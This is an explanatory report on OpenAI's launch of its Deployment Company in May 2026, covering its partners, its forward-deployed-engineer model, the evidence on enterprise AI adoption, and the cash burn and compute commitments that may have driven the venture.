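# OpenAI's push for enterprise revenue and the financial pressures behind its Deployment Company

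## What OpenAI launched in May 2026 and how it earns its money

The OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) builds and installs AI systems inside other organisations. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched it on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion from investors to expand the operation and buy other firms. OpenAI owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) described DeployCo as a standalone business unit that would also work as an extension of OpenAI, so customers could deal with either or both.

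DeployCo mostly sells skilled labour. It employs forward deployed engineers (FDEs), who work inside a customer's organisation and build systems on OpenAI's models. The American software company Palantir pioneered the role. According to OpenAI, a typical job begins with a study of where AI could be worth most to the customer. The customer's managers and the engineers then choose a few workflows. For each one, the engineers design, build and test a system, connect it to the customer's data, software and internal controls, and put it into daily use. OpenAI gave no prices in the announcement, but the Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* reported in April that DeployCo would charge clients for this work.

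### Partners, price and staff

OpenAI announced 19 partners and named 15 of them.

| Type | Partners named by OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Private equity firms | TPG (lead), Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield (co-leads), Warburg Pincus, WCAS |
| Other investment firms | B Capital, Emergence Capital, Goanna |
| Banks | BBVA, Goldman Sachs |
| Telecoms company | SoftBank Corp. |
| Consultancies and systems integrators | Bain & Company, Capgemini, McKinsey & Company |

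Bain Capital, which buys companies, is a separate firm from Bain & Company, which advises them. All 19 partners appear to have invested, since Weil, the law firm advising Brookfield, wrote that Brookfield was investing alongside 18 others. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds a sixteenth name, Dragoneer Investment Group.

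A private equity firm buys companies with its investors' money, changes how they run and later sells them. While it owns these companies, they are called its portfolio companies, and it has considerable influence over what software they buy. The Financial Times reported that portfolio companies would be DeployCo's main clients. OpenAI said its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and that the consultancies and integrators work with many thousands more. DeployCo's investors therefore brought a large share of its likely customers as well as capital.

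The consultancies are the more surprising investors, since DeployCo does work that they also sell. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* suggested that either they were paying for an early view of OpenAI's plans, which they could pass on to clients, or OpenAI had talked them into funding their own replacement.

Press accounts value DeployCo at either $10 billion, the agreed value of the business before the new investment (its pre-money valuation), or $14 billion, which includes the $4 billion invested. If these were ordinary shares, $4 billion would buy a little under 29% of the company, which fits with OpenAI keeping a majority. But Axios reported that the investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. OpenAI also holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than other shares, according to a person who described the structure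 to the Financial Times.

To staff the new company OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a London AI consultancy that dates from 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*. Tomoro's clients include the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic, the toymaker Mattel and the games company Supercell. OpenAI said the purchase would bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists "from day one". The deal still needed regulatory approval, though, and OpenAI expected it to close only in the following months. Sixteen days after the launch, Cleary Gottlieb's *BBVA's Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026) still described the purchase as pending. Until it closed, DeployCo had to rely on a smaller group: the Financial Times had reported in April that Brad Lightcap, until recently OpenAI's chief operating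 officer, was managing the venture and had overseen the hiring of dozens of FDEs, and that OpenAI would lend it staff. (A second purchase, of the applied-AI firm Northslope, followed in July, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, reported.)

### Eight weeks of negotiation

The public record of the deal begins in mid-March, and until May it consists almost entirely of what unnamed people told reporters.

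- 16 March: Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) described advanced talks with TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield over a joint venture with a pre-money valuation of about $10 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) gave the same valuation and put the investors' commitment at about $4 billion.
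- 17 March: A source told Axios, for Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026), that the venture would probably be a majority-owned subsidiary of OpenAI with a staff of forward deployed engineers.
- 23 March: Two people told Reuters that OpenAI was offering the guaranteed return; Khaleej Times' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) carried the story. Three sources said the offer also included early access to new models.
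- 22 April: The Financial Times reported OpenAI's own stake. It would put in $500 million of its equity at first, with an option to add $1 billion later, and the outside investors would commit their money for five years.
- 4 May: The funding closed. MT Newswires' *OpenAI Forms $10 Billion AI Deployment Venture With Private Equity Backing* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that OpenAI had secured more than $4 billion from 19 investors. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was pursuing a $1.5 billion venture of its own, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) noted that day.
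- 11 May: OpenAI announced the company, its partners and the agreement to buy Tomoro.

The valuation, the sum and the four lead investors were the same in May as in the March reports, but the number of backers had grown. OpenAI had also confirmed the general idea in March, when Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told Reuters that it was "building a deployment arm that works directly with enterprises and partners", in a statement that appears in LexisNexis' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*. The return and the size of OpenAI's own stake are less well supported. Neither figure is in the launch announcement, and Palyekar, writing up the Financial Times story for Reuters, noted that the agency could not immediately verify it.

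### Where OpenAI's revenue comes from

Before DeployCo, OpenAI mainly sold access to software. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that the company first sold subscriptions to individuals, then added workplace subscriptions, then charges that rise with use, and most recently advertising and shopping.

Most people use ChatGPT without paying. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the rest. Its trial of ads in ChatGPT passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, and by the end of August the figure had reached $1 billion, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.

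Employers buy ChatGPT by the seat, paying for each employee who uses it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 9 million paying business users in late February. The company also sells Codex, an agent that writes and changes software on a programmer's instructions. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users at that point and more than 2 million a month later.

The remaining large source of revenue is the API, or application programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests to OpenAI's models. A retailer could use it to draft replies to complaints inside its existing help-desk system, without its staff ever opening ChatGPT. Customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In March the API was handling more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

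Enterprise revenue usually means ChatGPT seats for businesses, the API and Codex. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work* counts as a business customer any organisation that pays for business use, either through ChatGPT for Work or directly through the developer platform. 孙 likewise puts Codex and the API on the enterprise side, and paid subscriptions and advertising on the consumer side. OpenAI put enterprise at more than 40% of its revenue in March, but it publishes no exact boundary between the two. An accountant who pays for a personal ChatGPT subscription and uses it at the office, for example, would presumably count as a consumer.

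### Reading the financial figures

OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish quarterly accounts. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its own announcements, in which it chooses the figures to share, and from people who describe investor documents to reporters. Several of the financial measures are easy to confuse.

Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI hit $25B annualized revenue by February's end* that OpenAI multiplies its last four weeks of revenue by 12. A run rate of $25 billion therefore means OpenAI took in about $2.1 billion in four weeks. A year has 13 such periods, so the method slightly understates a year of steady sales. The figure is a projection that holds only if customers keep spending at the same pace.

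OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's account as 孙 relays it. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, so OpenAI's costs were about $20.9 billion. The loss matches the adjusted margin of minus 109% in the same account, so it appears to be an adjusted figure, which leaves out some costs, notably pay in shares.

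Cash burn is the cash a company uses beyond what its business brings in. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Burn and loss can differ widely in any one year. If a company pays $5 billion today for servers it will use for five years, it spends the cash immediately, but its accounts spread the cost over that period. Paying employees in shares, by contrast, adds to the loss without using cash.

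Compute commitments are contracts to pay for data-centre capacity in future years. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a briefing published alongside The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. Some of these contracts are more binding than others, and either side can leave the SpaceX one with 90 days' notice. Friar wrote that OpenAI has to secure capacity years ahead. It must therefore estimate how much it needs well before it knows how many customers will be paying for it. Friar wrote that the company tries to limit the risk by writing flexibility into its contracts and releasing money in stages as demand appears.

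### OpenAI's position in spring 2026

OpenAI's revenue was large and growing when it negotiated the DeployCo deal. Muppidi put its annualised revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and above $25 billion at the end of February, a rise of 17% in two months. OpenAI said on 31 March that it was generating $2 billion a month, which is about $24 billion a year. The Information later reported actual first-quarter revenue of nearly $6 billion, close to a quarter of either the $24 billion or the $25 billion annual figure.

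OpenAI had also just finished the largest fundraising in its history. On 27 February it announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon accounted for $50 billion of the investment, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank for $30 billion each. Others joined over the next month, including individuals who invested more than $3 billion through banks. The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the new money, or about 34 times its annualised revenue at the time.

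OpenAI described the $122 billion as committed capital, and not all of it was available to spend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion. OpenAI also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which it had not drawn on.

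DeployCo's $4 billion equals about 3% of the March round. TPG, which leads the DeployCo partners, also co-led the March round, and Goanna and Dragoneer took part in both. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, and by November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

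OpenAI had just raised $122 billion when it promised outside investors a minimum return in exchange for $4 billion more. There are three main explanations for why it did so. OpenAI's own is that businesses want AI but cannot put it to work unless someone sends engineers to help. The second is that OpenAI needed more business revenue, and someone to share the cost of winning it, because it was losing money heavily, had reportedly missed growth targets and had a chief executive on trial. The third is that Anthropic was ahead among business customers and was preparing a similar venture, and OpenAI wanted to catch up before those customers settled on a supplier.

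## OpenAI's case: companies want AI but cannot put it to work alone

OpenAI's explanation for DeployCo starts from the "capability overhang", which its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. If models can already do far more than companies ask of them, a better model would not help those companies much. They lack people who can fit the models into their systems and working habits, and DeployCo sells the time of such people.

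OpenAI was making this argument months before the launch. Its December report, *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), attributes slow progress to "organizational readiness" rather than to the models or tools. About one in four enterprises had not switched on the connectors that let ChatGPT read their internal data. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never tried its data-analysis tool.

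OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, provides better evidence. It ranks business customers by how many tokens the models generate per active user. In June, customers in the top tenth got 8.3 times as many tokens per user as those in the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. They all had access to the same models, so the models alone cannot explain the gap. The type of business cannot explain it either, because the gap was large within every industry, from 5.3 times in manufacturing to 11.7 times in information and technology.

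OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value. Agents generate far more text than chatbots do, so a company that gives its programmers Codex will rise sharply in the ranking whether or not it earns anything from the change. The middle tenth are therefore not necessarily missing out on 8.3 times the value.

### Dresser's plan for business customers

Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, set out the company's plan in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) on 8 April, about five weeks before the launch. She had met hundreds of customers in her first 90 days and wrote that she had never seen conviction spread so quickly across industries. OpenAI's new customers included Goldman Sachs (soon to be a DeployCo investor), Phillips and State Farm, and business was growing with existing customers such as Cursor, DoorDash, Thermo Fisher and LY Corporation.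 She reported that Codex had reached 3 million weekly users and repeated the figures for API traffic and enterprise's share of revenue that OpenAI had published in March.

These figures are good evidence that businesses want OpenAI's products, but weaker evidence that they want its engineers, because a programmer can start using Codex without their help.

Dresser's plan had two parts. The first was Frontier, a platform on which companies build, run and control AI agents. OpenAI (2026) had released it to a limited set of customers on 5 February, with HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first. Frontier connects a company's data warehouses, customer records and internal applications so that all its agents work from the same information. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, which limit the systems it can use, as an employee's login does. A customer-service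 agent could look up a complaint, check it against company policy, record the outcome and pass only the difficult cases to a person. Frontier can also manage agents the customer built itself or bought from another supplier.

The other part was a "superapp" for employees, which would combine ChatGPT, Codex and an agent that browses the web. Managers would control a company's agents through Frontier, and staff would give the agents work through the superapp. In June, Fortune (2026) relayed a newspaper report, based on accounts from unnamed current and former employees, that OpenAI would begin turning ChatGPT into this product within weeks. By then, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users.

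Dresser called OpenAI "a deployment company" as well as a research company, but she did not mention the joint venture it was then negotiating.

### From personal accounts to company contracts

OpenAI thinks ChatGPT's popularity gives it a way into companies. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts enterprise mojo with 1 million business customers* compares this to how Apple entered the workplace, through employees who brought in the devices they already used at home. The path from a personal account to a large contract has five steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

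1. Employees already know ChatGPT. OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) claims that trials are shorter and rollouts easier as a result, but gives no figures for either. Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, adds that personal use builds trust in the brand. Many people know the product only slightly, though. The technology analyst Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, notes that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day.
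2. The employer buys seats. OpenAI had more than 7 million workplace seats in November 2025 and more than 9 million paying business users by late February. Sales are clearly growing, but the totals don't reveal how many employers bought seats because their staff were already using ChatGPT. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, an OpenAI working paper, studied the company's own customer records but left out personal accounts, so they could not test the link.
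3. Use grows, and spreads to coding and agents. Chatterji and colleagues found that the number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold. If the June total was 1, existing customers added about 3 of the 6 units of growth, or half. Nearly all of this came from ordinary ChatGPT. Agents took over quickly after that, and by June 2026 Codex was producing 64% of the combined total.
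4. The company connects its agents to its own data. In June, 21% of weekly users at the heaviest-using tenth of customers used plugins, which link agents to company data and tools. At typical customers only 9% did.
5. Spending moves from seats to usage. In April, according to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026), the company introduced seats for Codex alone, with no fixed fee and a charge for each token. It stopped selling new ones on its Business plan in June, but OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes larger contracts that also charge by the token. The prices show where OpenAI wants spending to go. They do not show how much has moved.

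So there is good evidence that customers use more after they sign up, but little evidence that personal accounts led them to sign up. Most customers struggle to connect agents to company data. An insurance clerk who likes ChatGPT may persuade her employer to buy her a seat, but she cannot give an agent access to the claims database, decide what it may change there, or check its work on thousands of claims. If OpenAI is right, companies need outside engineers for this work.

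### How the engineers work

DeployCo's engineers study a customer's business, choose a few workflows with its managers and build a system for each. An example that OpenAI published with Frontier, before DeployCo existed, illustrates the work. Millions of hardware tests had failed at an unnamed customer, and its engineers were spending nearly half their time searching simulation logs, internal documents and code for the causes. OpenAI's system gathers this material for each failure, investigates, and proposes the most likely cause and what to do next. The time to find a cause fell from about four hours to a few minutes. OpenAI does not say how often the system gets the cause wrong or what it cost to build.

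A ChatGPT seat would not have been enough here, because the evidence was scattered across several internal systems, and someone had to connect them and work out what a good diagnosis looks like.

OpenAI also expects to learn from these jobs. Its forward deployed engineers tell its researchers where the models fall short on real work. OpenAI said at the launch that DeployCo's engineers would build with its coming models in mind. That could spare customers from paying for an elaborate workaround that the next model makes unnecessary.

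Palantir used its engineers in much the same way. It placed them inside intelligence agencies, and later companies, to connect scattered databases to its software and adapt the software to each customer's problems. Palantir then built what they learned into the product, so later customers needed less custom work. The custom work was expensive at first. Before its 2020 stock-market listing, Palantir told investors that it ran early pilots at little or no charge and took a loss on them, expecting to earn the money back as customers expanded their use of the software.

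OpenAI hopes for a similar pattern, in which the engineers' visit leads to years of growing use. But DeployCo reportedly charges for its engineers' work, so it need not lose money on the first job. It may also find customers harder to keep than Palantir did. Leaving Palantir meant replacing the software its engineers had installed, while a company could in principle switch its agents from OpenAI's models to a rival's. Moving everything it had set up in Frontier would still take some effort.

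### Why consultancies would help a competitor

OpenAI already had partners for this kind of work. In February it signed multi-year agreements with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini, which it called the Frontier Alliances. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and BCG help a client's leaders decide where to begin and how to reorganise. Accenture and Capgemini also advise, and they connect Frontier to the client's systems and data. Each consultancy invests in a dedicated practice and in teams that OpenAI will certify on its technology. In return it gets technical help, a view of OpenAI's plans, and access to OpenAI's product and research teams.

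OpenAI needs the consultancies for their contacts and the size of their workforces. According to TechInformed, Dresser told CNBC that the consultancies already have deep relationships with the companies OpenAI wants to reach, and that demand is too great for any one firm to meet. If a job takes five people, Tomoro's roughly 150 employees can serve 30 clients at a time, while DeployCo's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Accenture alone was giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff.

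The consultancies are joining partly because their clients are asking for AI anyway, and a consultancy that can't supply it will lose them to one that can. Installing a system also creates further work, since somebody has to retrain the staff, change who is responsible for what, and keep the system running. The consultancies have not tied themselves to OpenAI. All four had already made deals with its rivals, including Anthropic and Mistral, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*.

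McKinsey and Capgemini later invested in DeployCo, but BCG and Accenture are not among the investors OpenAI has named. DeployCo's engineers connect software to clients' systems, which is also a large part of Capgemini's business, so Capgemini may have wanted a stake in a company it would be competing with anyway.

### How many companies get a return

OpenAI's case rests on the claim that companies struggle to get value from AI. Surveys mostly suggest that companies do struggle, but the share reporting a benefit depends heavily on the question asked.

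In November 2025, OpenAI cited a Wharton study in which 75% of enterprises reported a positive return on AI and fewer than 5% a negative one. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, operating profit, in McKinsey's annual survey of 1,719 people, which ran in May and June. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots to wider use rose from 38% to 44%. Far more respondents, 80%, said AI had made them more productive as individuals.

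*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, has the least encouraging results. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey ran from [November 2025 to January 2026], before most of the growth in agents that OpenAI describes. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

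These results can all be true. A bank that spends $1 million on AI and saves $2 million has doubled its money, but if it earns $1 billion a year, its managers will hardly notice the gain in its profits.

Several findings support OpenAI's account of what holds companies back. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that most firms used AI widely but shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions, which is roughly the problem OpenAI describes. In the McKinsey survey, the 6% of respondents who reported the largest effect on profits tended to work for organisations that had redesigned their workflows around AI rather than adding it to existing ones.

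Size matters as well. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share that had moved AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Many companies that private equity firms own are in the smaller group, and they are less likely to have engineers who could do the work themselves. I'd expect DeployCo's

 pitch to be strongest there.

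Other findings weaken the case for DeployCo. About 20% of respondents told McKinsey that running costs, including the price of tokens, had limited their use of AI, and more engineers would not make tokens cheaper. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Lieven Van der Veken, a McKinsey senior partner, says in the report that many leaders used to assume they needed an outside partner to move quickly, and now ask what it would take to build AI tools themselves. McKinsey has invested in DeployCo and sells advice on redesigning workflows, so its praise for redesigned workflows deserves some suspicion. Van der Veken's remark is more believable because it runs against McKinsey's interest.

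### An installation problem or a product problem

A supplier has an obvious reason to prefer OpenAI's diagnosis. If customers get little from AI because they have installed it badly, the supplier can sell them more of it, along with some help. If the product is unreliable or doesn't suit their work, the supplier has to fix it or charge less. Evans bluntly objects that talk of a capability gap looks like a way to avoid admitting that a product has not found its market. He is writing mainly about consumers, but the point also applies to companies. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made an argument similar to OpenAI's shortly before Simo did.

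A related problem is that OpenAI's evidence mostly measures use. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the company for treating heavier use as if it were higher productivity. Heavier use raises OpenAI's revenue when customers pay by the token, but it is harder to establish whether it raises the customers' own revenue. Chatterji and colleagues found that the American public companies that used ChatGPT Enterprise most intensively tended to have higher revenue per employee, but this may be because successful companies have more money and staff to devote to AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no consistent link between deeper adoption and revenue per employee.

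OpenAI's best answer to the objection that its models are not good enough for office work is that some customers use the same models much more than others. Organisations that had already tried them increased their use nearly fourfold in nine months. That much growth suggests that at least some have found work the models do well, although companies can waste money on software for a while. Others could presumably learn to do the same with help.

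That answer works best for programming. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* explains that software came first because a codebase gives an agent clear context and tests show whether its work is right. In much other office work, the context is missing, the task is hard to specify and there is no clear way to check the result. Engineers can supply some of the context and checks. But OpenAI also expects better models to make more of this work possible, which means that part of the gap comes from the limits of current technology and that some of what DeployCo sells today could become unnecessary.

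The shortage of skilled installers is probably real, especially at smaller companies, even if OpenAI overstates how much of the problem it explains. But OpenAI could respond to that shortage by hiring more engineers. It already employed some, had four large consultancies training more, and had plenty of new money to hire others. OpenAI could argue that private equity firms bring influence over thousands of possible customers and experience in changing how companies run, which money can't easily buy. That would explain why OpenAI wanted them as partners, but not the guaranteed return.

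## The case that financial pressure drove the launch

OpenAI had agreed to buy far more computing power than its revenue could pay for, and by early 2026 revenue was reportedly growing more slowly than its managers had planned. On this view, OpenAI set up DeployCo to sell faster to businesses, whose contracts are larger than individual subscriptions and usually recur. Axios pointed out in March that working with private equity firms is much quicker than approaching each of the companies they own separately. Speed mattered because OpenAI hoped to go public before the end of the year.

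OpenAI's forecasts show how much it was counting on business customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* summarises internal documents seen by The Information. OpenAI expected its sales to businesses, including ChatGPT Enterprise but not the API, to grow from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030. Those sales would have to roughly double every year.

DeployCo could also spread the cost of that growth. Custom engineering takes a lot of people, and the outside investors' $4 billion could pay for engineers whom OpenAI would otherwise have had to hire with its own cash. This would save OpenAI cash, but OpenAI would normally still have to report DeployCo's losses in its own accounts because it controls the company. This part of the argument is an inference from the deal's structure.

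### The Wall Street Journal's report

The most damaging evidence came out on 27 April, two weeks before the launch, when the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had missed its own goals for users and revenue. Durán summarises the report in *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*. OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. It also missed its revenue target for that year after Google's chatbot, Gemini, grew quickly in the final months. In early 2026 it missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses. It was also struggling with subscribers cancelling, according to AAP's *OpenAI falls short of revenue, user targets* (2026).

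Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly told other leaders she worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Directors had been looking more closely at the company's data-centre deals and questioned why chief executive Sam Altman wanted still more computing power while the business was slowing. Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, which sometimes put them at odds with Altman.

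The user goal is the only missed target with a published number. In February, two months after the deadline, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, a tenth short of the goal. That was still 125% more than a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

The missed revenue target for 2025 is harder to interpret. The documents The Information saw show revenue of $13.1 billion, $100 million above OpenAI's forecast. Both reports could be right if OpenAI had one figure for investors and a more ambitious one for its staff. Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, that the Journal had not made clear whether OpenAI missed its ordinary projections or its stretch targets, or by how much.

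Figures that came out only in June suggest that the first quarter really was slow. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), which relays reporting from The Information. Its annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, or about $1.8 billion every four weeks. Sales at that pace would have brought in about the same $5.7 billion over the quarter. Yet its annualised revenue had reportedly risen 17% by the end of February. Either sales fell back in March or, more likely, the two figures are based on different ways of counting revenue.

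### How fast OpenAI expected to use up its cash

The best figures available in May 2026 came from the same internal documents. OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025 and expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. The table shows the cash flow forecasts it made on three occasions, in billions of dollars, with cash burn as negative numbers.

| Year | Forecast in first quarter of 2025 | Forecast in third quarter of 2025 | Forecast in first quarter of 2026 |
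| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |

OpenAI had tripled its forecast for 2026 cash burn in a single year. It now expected to burn $218 billion over four years before it brought in more cash than it used. It had also raised its revenue forecasts through 2030 by about 27% in total, but it expected costs to rise by more.

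In June, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's net loss had grown from $5 billion in 2024 to about $39 billion in 2025. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that most of the increase was an accounting charge linked to OpenAI's old corporate structure, under which investors held convertible rights instead of ordinary shares. Because the charge used no cash, the $8 billion is more useful for judging whether OpenAI could pay its bills.

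OpenAI had about $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025, and its record fundraising round in March added $122 billion on paper. It was forecast to burn $167 billion from 2026 to 2028, so the combined $162 billion would run out shortly before the end of 2028. Without the $35 billion that Amazon had made conditional, the money would run out around the middle of that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* cites a similar estimate from the Journal, which reported that OpenAI could spend the $122 billion within three years even if it hit its revenue targets.

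OpenAI was in no danger of running out of cash in May 2026. But even if everything went to plan, it would have to persuade investors to provide at least another $56 billion before 2030.

### How much computing power OpenAI had promised to buy

Most reports in the spring put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $600 billion. The figure seems to come from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026), published on 20 February, cited one unnamed person as saying that the company was telling investors it planned to spend about that much by 2030. OpenAI had earlier spoken of committing more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure "in the coming years". The Next Web treats the lower figure as a cut, but the two figures may cover different periods, so part of the difference could be spending after 2030.

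The reports also often don't distinguish planned spending from contracted spending. The Decoder writes that Altman's deals locked OpenAI into spending the $600 billion, while Ghaffary's source described a plan.

The highest estimate is from Rolfes (2026), whose *OpenAI*, a note for the research firm PitchBook dated 28 April, put OpenAI's obligations to seven suppliers at more than $1.15 trillion. The amounts in the note's chart add up to $1.25 trillion, apparently because the $1.15 trillion figure leaves out a recent $100 billion extension of the Amazon contract. The largest obligations in the chart are $350 billion to the chipmaker Broadcom, $300 billion to the software and cloud company Oracle, and $250 billion to Microsoft.

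Rolfes's claim that these commitments "do not flex downward" is too strong for at least one of them. CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre capacity, announced its OpenAI contracts as worth "up to" about $22.4 billion in total, and Rolfes counts the full amount. Munster told Roytburg that OpenAI's computing contracts depend on how fast the company grows, and Friar had written in January about building flexibility into them. The contracts are private, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI could cancel or postpone, or what that would cost.

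The Oracle contract looks the most dangerous. Spread evenly over five years from 2027, it would cost $60 billion a year. OpenAI expected about $62 billion of revenue in 2027, so it would owe Oracle nearly all of that revenue before paying for staff, research or any other data centre.

### Why slower growth would be dangerous

Suppose OpenAI's revenue reaches the $30 billion it expected for 2026, then grows 60% to $48 billion in 2027 instead of the $62 billion it forecast. Most companies could respond to such a shortfall by hiring fewer people or buying fewer supplies. But OpenAI would already have ordered capacity for a $62 billion business, and if it could not get out of those contracts, the missing $14 billion would raise its cash burn from $57 billion to $71 billion.

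Slower revenue growth would increase the amount OpenAI had to raise. It would also make the money harder to raise, because investors would have reason to think the company was worth less. OpenAI's valuation in March was about 34 times its annualised revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue grows very quickly.

Ordering too little computing capacity is also expensive. In 2025 demand for ChatGPT and the API was higher than OpenAI had expected, so it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. This helped push its adjusted gross margin, roughly the share of revenue left after paying to run its models, down to 33%, against a target of 46%. If Altman expected demand to keep exceeding forecasts, large early orders would save money, so his push for more computing power was not necessarily reckless.

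Business customers could make OpenAI's computing contracts less risky. A company that has built its claims department around OpenAI's agents is less likely to leave in a bad month than someone paying for a personal subscription, and steadier revenue makes fixed bills easier to cover. This is probably the best argument for a link between those contracts and DeployCo. But serving a large business customer also takes computing power, so OpenAI gains only if it charges well above the cost of running the models.

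### How OpenAI, its suppliers and its investors replied

OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait" and said its businesses were "firing on all cylinders". Altman and Friar said in a joint statement that the story of a rift was "ridiculous" and that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as ...". Steve Sharpe, a spokesman, said the enterprise business was in its best position ever.

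In the published accounts, OpenAI denies the disagreement and the gloom but not the missed targets. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, quotes an OpenAI newsroom post that instead lists "breakout Codex growth" and enterprise products on every cloud among the "real leading indicators". Codex was growing quickly, but that does not show whether total revenue was on target.

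Rolfes took the joint denial as a sign that the report was accurate, arguing that healthy companies do not need to announce that their leaders agree. This reasoning is weak because Altman and Friar would have had just as much reason to deny a false story that was pulling down their partners' share prices. Commentators could also have taken silence as confirmation.

Investors took the report seriously. SoftBank, which owned about 11% of OpenAI and had sold its Nvidia stake to help pay for that holding, closed almost 10% lower in Tokyo on 28 April, according to Reuters' *Oracle, CoreWeave lead AI selloff on OpenAI growth concerns* (2026). In New York, Oracle closed about 4% lower and CoreWeave about 5%. These falls do not confirm the report, because traders were reacting to the same article as everyone else.

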